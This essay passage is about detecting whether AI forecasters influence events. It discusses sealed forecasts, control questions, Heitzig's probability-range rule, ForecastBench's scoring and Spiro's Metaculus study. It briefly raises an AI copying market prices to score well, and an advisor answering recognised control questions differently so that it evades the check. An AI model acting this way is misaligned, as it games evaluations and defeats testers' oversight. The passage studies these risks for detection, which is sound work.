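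A control comparison could help outsiders, who usually can't observe how a company trains its models. Suppose each new version's published forecasts of influenceable outcomes are more accurate than the last version's, but its sealed forecasts and its forecasts of control outcomes are not. Developers may then be choosing versions by their results after release. The check needs sealed forecasts because control outcomes alone can't rule out the possibility that newer versions improved through better political data.

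### Answering with a range

Heitzig's set of probabilities, suggested for the founder's question, stops the system from choosing among self-consistent answers, but the forecast can still influence the event. The rule for fixing the set starts from the probability of the event if the system gives no answer. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the set is the range from this baseline to the value that repeated corrections would reach.

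In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, if the risk of a bank run would be 30% with no forecast, repeated corrections lower the forecast to 10%. The system would therefore answer "10% to 30%". A depositor could act on any value in that range, and the resulting risk would still fall within it.

The answer leaves out 90%, which would also come true if the system announced it. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, but for this bank it would give 10% to 90%, which is very little information for depositors. Sets are also hard to score in a way that rewards honesty, so a tester couldn't simply compare Brier scores. The tester could check whether events with a range of 10% to 30% happen between 10% and 30% of the time, but a system with very wide ranges would pass easily.

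Control outcomes provide a better check. Heitzig proves that the set of probabilities shrinks to a single one when the answer has no influence. A system that gives a range of probabilities for an event such as rain tomorrow has therefore misapplied the rule or misjudged its own influence. A single probability for a bank run implies that the forecast has no influence, which the tester can check by sealing some of the forecasts.

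### What ForecastBench's records can show

ForecastBench already contains forecasts of both influenceable and uninfluenceable outcomes. Paleka and colleagues list the fixed templates that its dataset questions follow, and one of these is about the weather.

| Source | Typical question | Could a forecast affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| DBnomics | Will the average temperature at a French weather station be higher on a later date than today? | No, unless someone tampers with the station |
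| Wikipedia | Will a chess player's rating rise? | Hardly |
| FRED | Will a measure of banks' borrowing costs rise? | Possibly |
| ACLED | Will a country have more protests than its recent average? | Possibly |
| Yahoo Finance | Will a company's share price rise? | Yes |
| Prediction markets and forecasting websites | Who will win an election? | Often |

The temperature questions are usable controls at short horizons, but Karger and colleagues' original collection had only 52 of them among more than 6,400 questions. The outcomes of the temperature questions also tend to be correlated. An advisor that can recognise control questions might answer them differently from the others.

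The leaderboard described in Karger and colleagues doesn't separate outcomes that forecasts can influence from those they can't. It reports scores for market and dataset questions, and the dataset questions cover temperatures, share prices and protests together. But the project releases the forecasts and outcomes, so anyone can calculate a score for each source.

A tester who used the official categories would probably get a false alarm. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested an AI system on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The results correspond to a Brier score of about 0.03 on market questions and 0.14 on dataset questions. That gap is almost twice the one produced by influence in the hypothetical trial, but the system can't have influenced the outcomes, because it made its forecasts after they were known. A simple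 baseline that used market prices and past frequencies, with no AI, had a similar gap (0.03 against 0.17). Murphy also estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in performance.

ForecastBench's scoring of market questions makes the comparison worse. Until a question resolves, the 2024 design scores a forecast against the latest crowd forecast instead of the outcome. If the market is at 72% and an AI forecasts 70%, its provisional score is 0.0004, whatever happens later. An AI that copies the price will therefore score very well on open market questions, but it has to produce its own forecast for a weather station. A tester should use only resolved questions and exclude forecasts that closely match the price.

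It's also unclear whether these forecasts count as published. ForecastBench (2025), a presentation by the benchmark's team, lists forecasts by language models and people, with their reasons, among the data the team regularly releases. According to the project's documentation, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *ForecastBench*, the data are available at a public address and the team updates them every night. Some questions have horizons of up to ten years, so anybody could read those forecasts long before the outcome. But few voters or investors are likely to look for advice in a benchmark's data files, and there is no record of who has done so.

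ForecastBench could make its data more useful by withholding a random half of its forecasts until the questions resolve, then comparing them with the published half. It has so few readers that the comparison would probably show no influence, and that result would reveal little about an advisor with a billion users. Still, it would be a cheap way to practice the trial and could uncover faults in how the tester seals and scores forecasts.

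### Whether AI forecasts have changed human ones

An AI's forecast can reach the public through human forecasters who consult it. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs of this on Metaculus. He first asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 questions that had already resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. When he excluded 154 questions whose answers he suspected the models had learned in training, the correlation was still 0.78.

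Part of this correlation is built into the measure. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. If two forecasters independently choose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and half of the events happen, their errors still have a correlation of about 0.92. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

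Spiro then took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was launched in November 2022 and compared the crowd's forecast just before that month with its forecast the following February. The crowd tended to move towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it also moved towards the truth, as the models' forecasts generally did. After allowing for this, he found no significant sign that the models had affected the crowd (p = 0.36). He estimates that if a model was ten percentage points above the crowd, the crowd moved up by about 0.2 points (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7).

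The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its own estimate. Spiro's standard error implies that an 80% chance would require about 1,300 questions, not the roughly 500 he suggests. The timing is a bigger weakness, because few forecasters can have been relying on ChatGPT in February 2023, and the models whose forecasts Spiro used did not exist yet. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than those models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to them. These reasons to expect little influence don't apply to people who consult the AI forecasters of 2026.

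If the current systems also share their errors, then when one advisor's forecast is sealed, readers who turn to another system may well get nearly the same number. The sealed and published records would then look alike even if AI forecasts as a whole were affecting banks. Spiro proposes giving AI assistance to a random subset of forecasters, which would show how far people adopt the forecasts. To find out whether adopting them changes events, a tester would have to randomise whole questions and withhold every major system's forecast on half of them, which would require the companies to cooperate.
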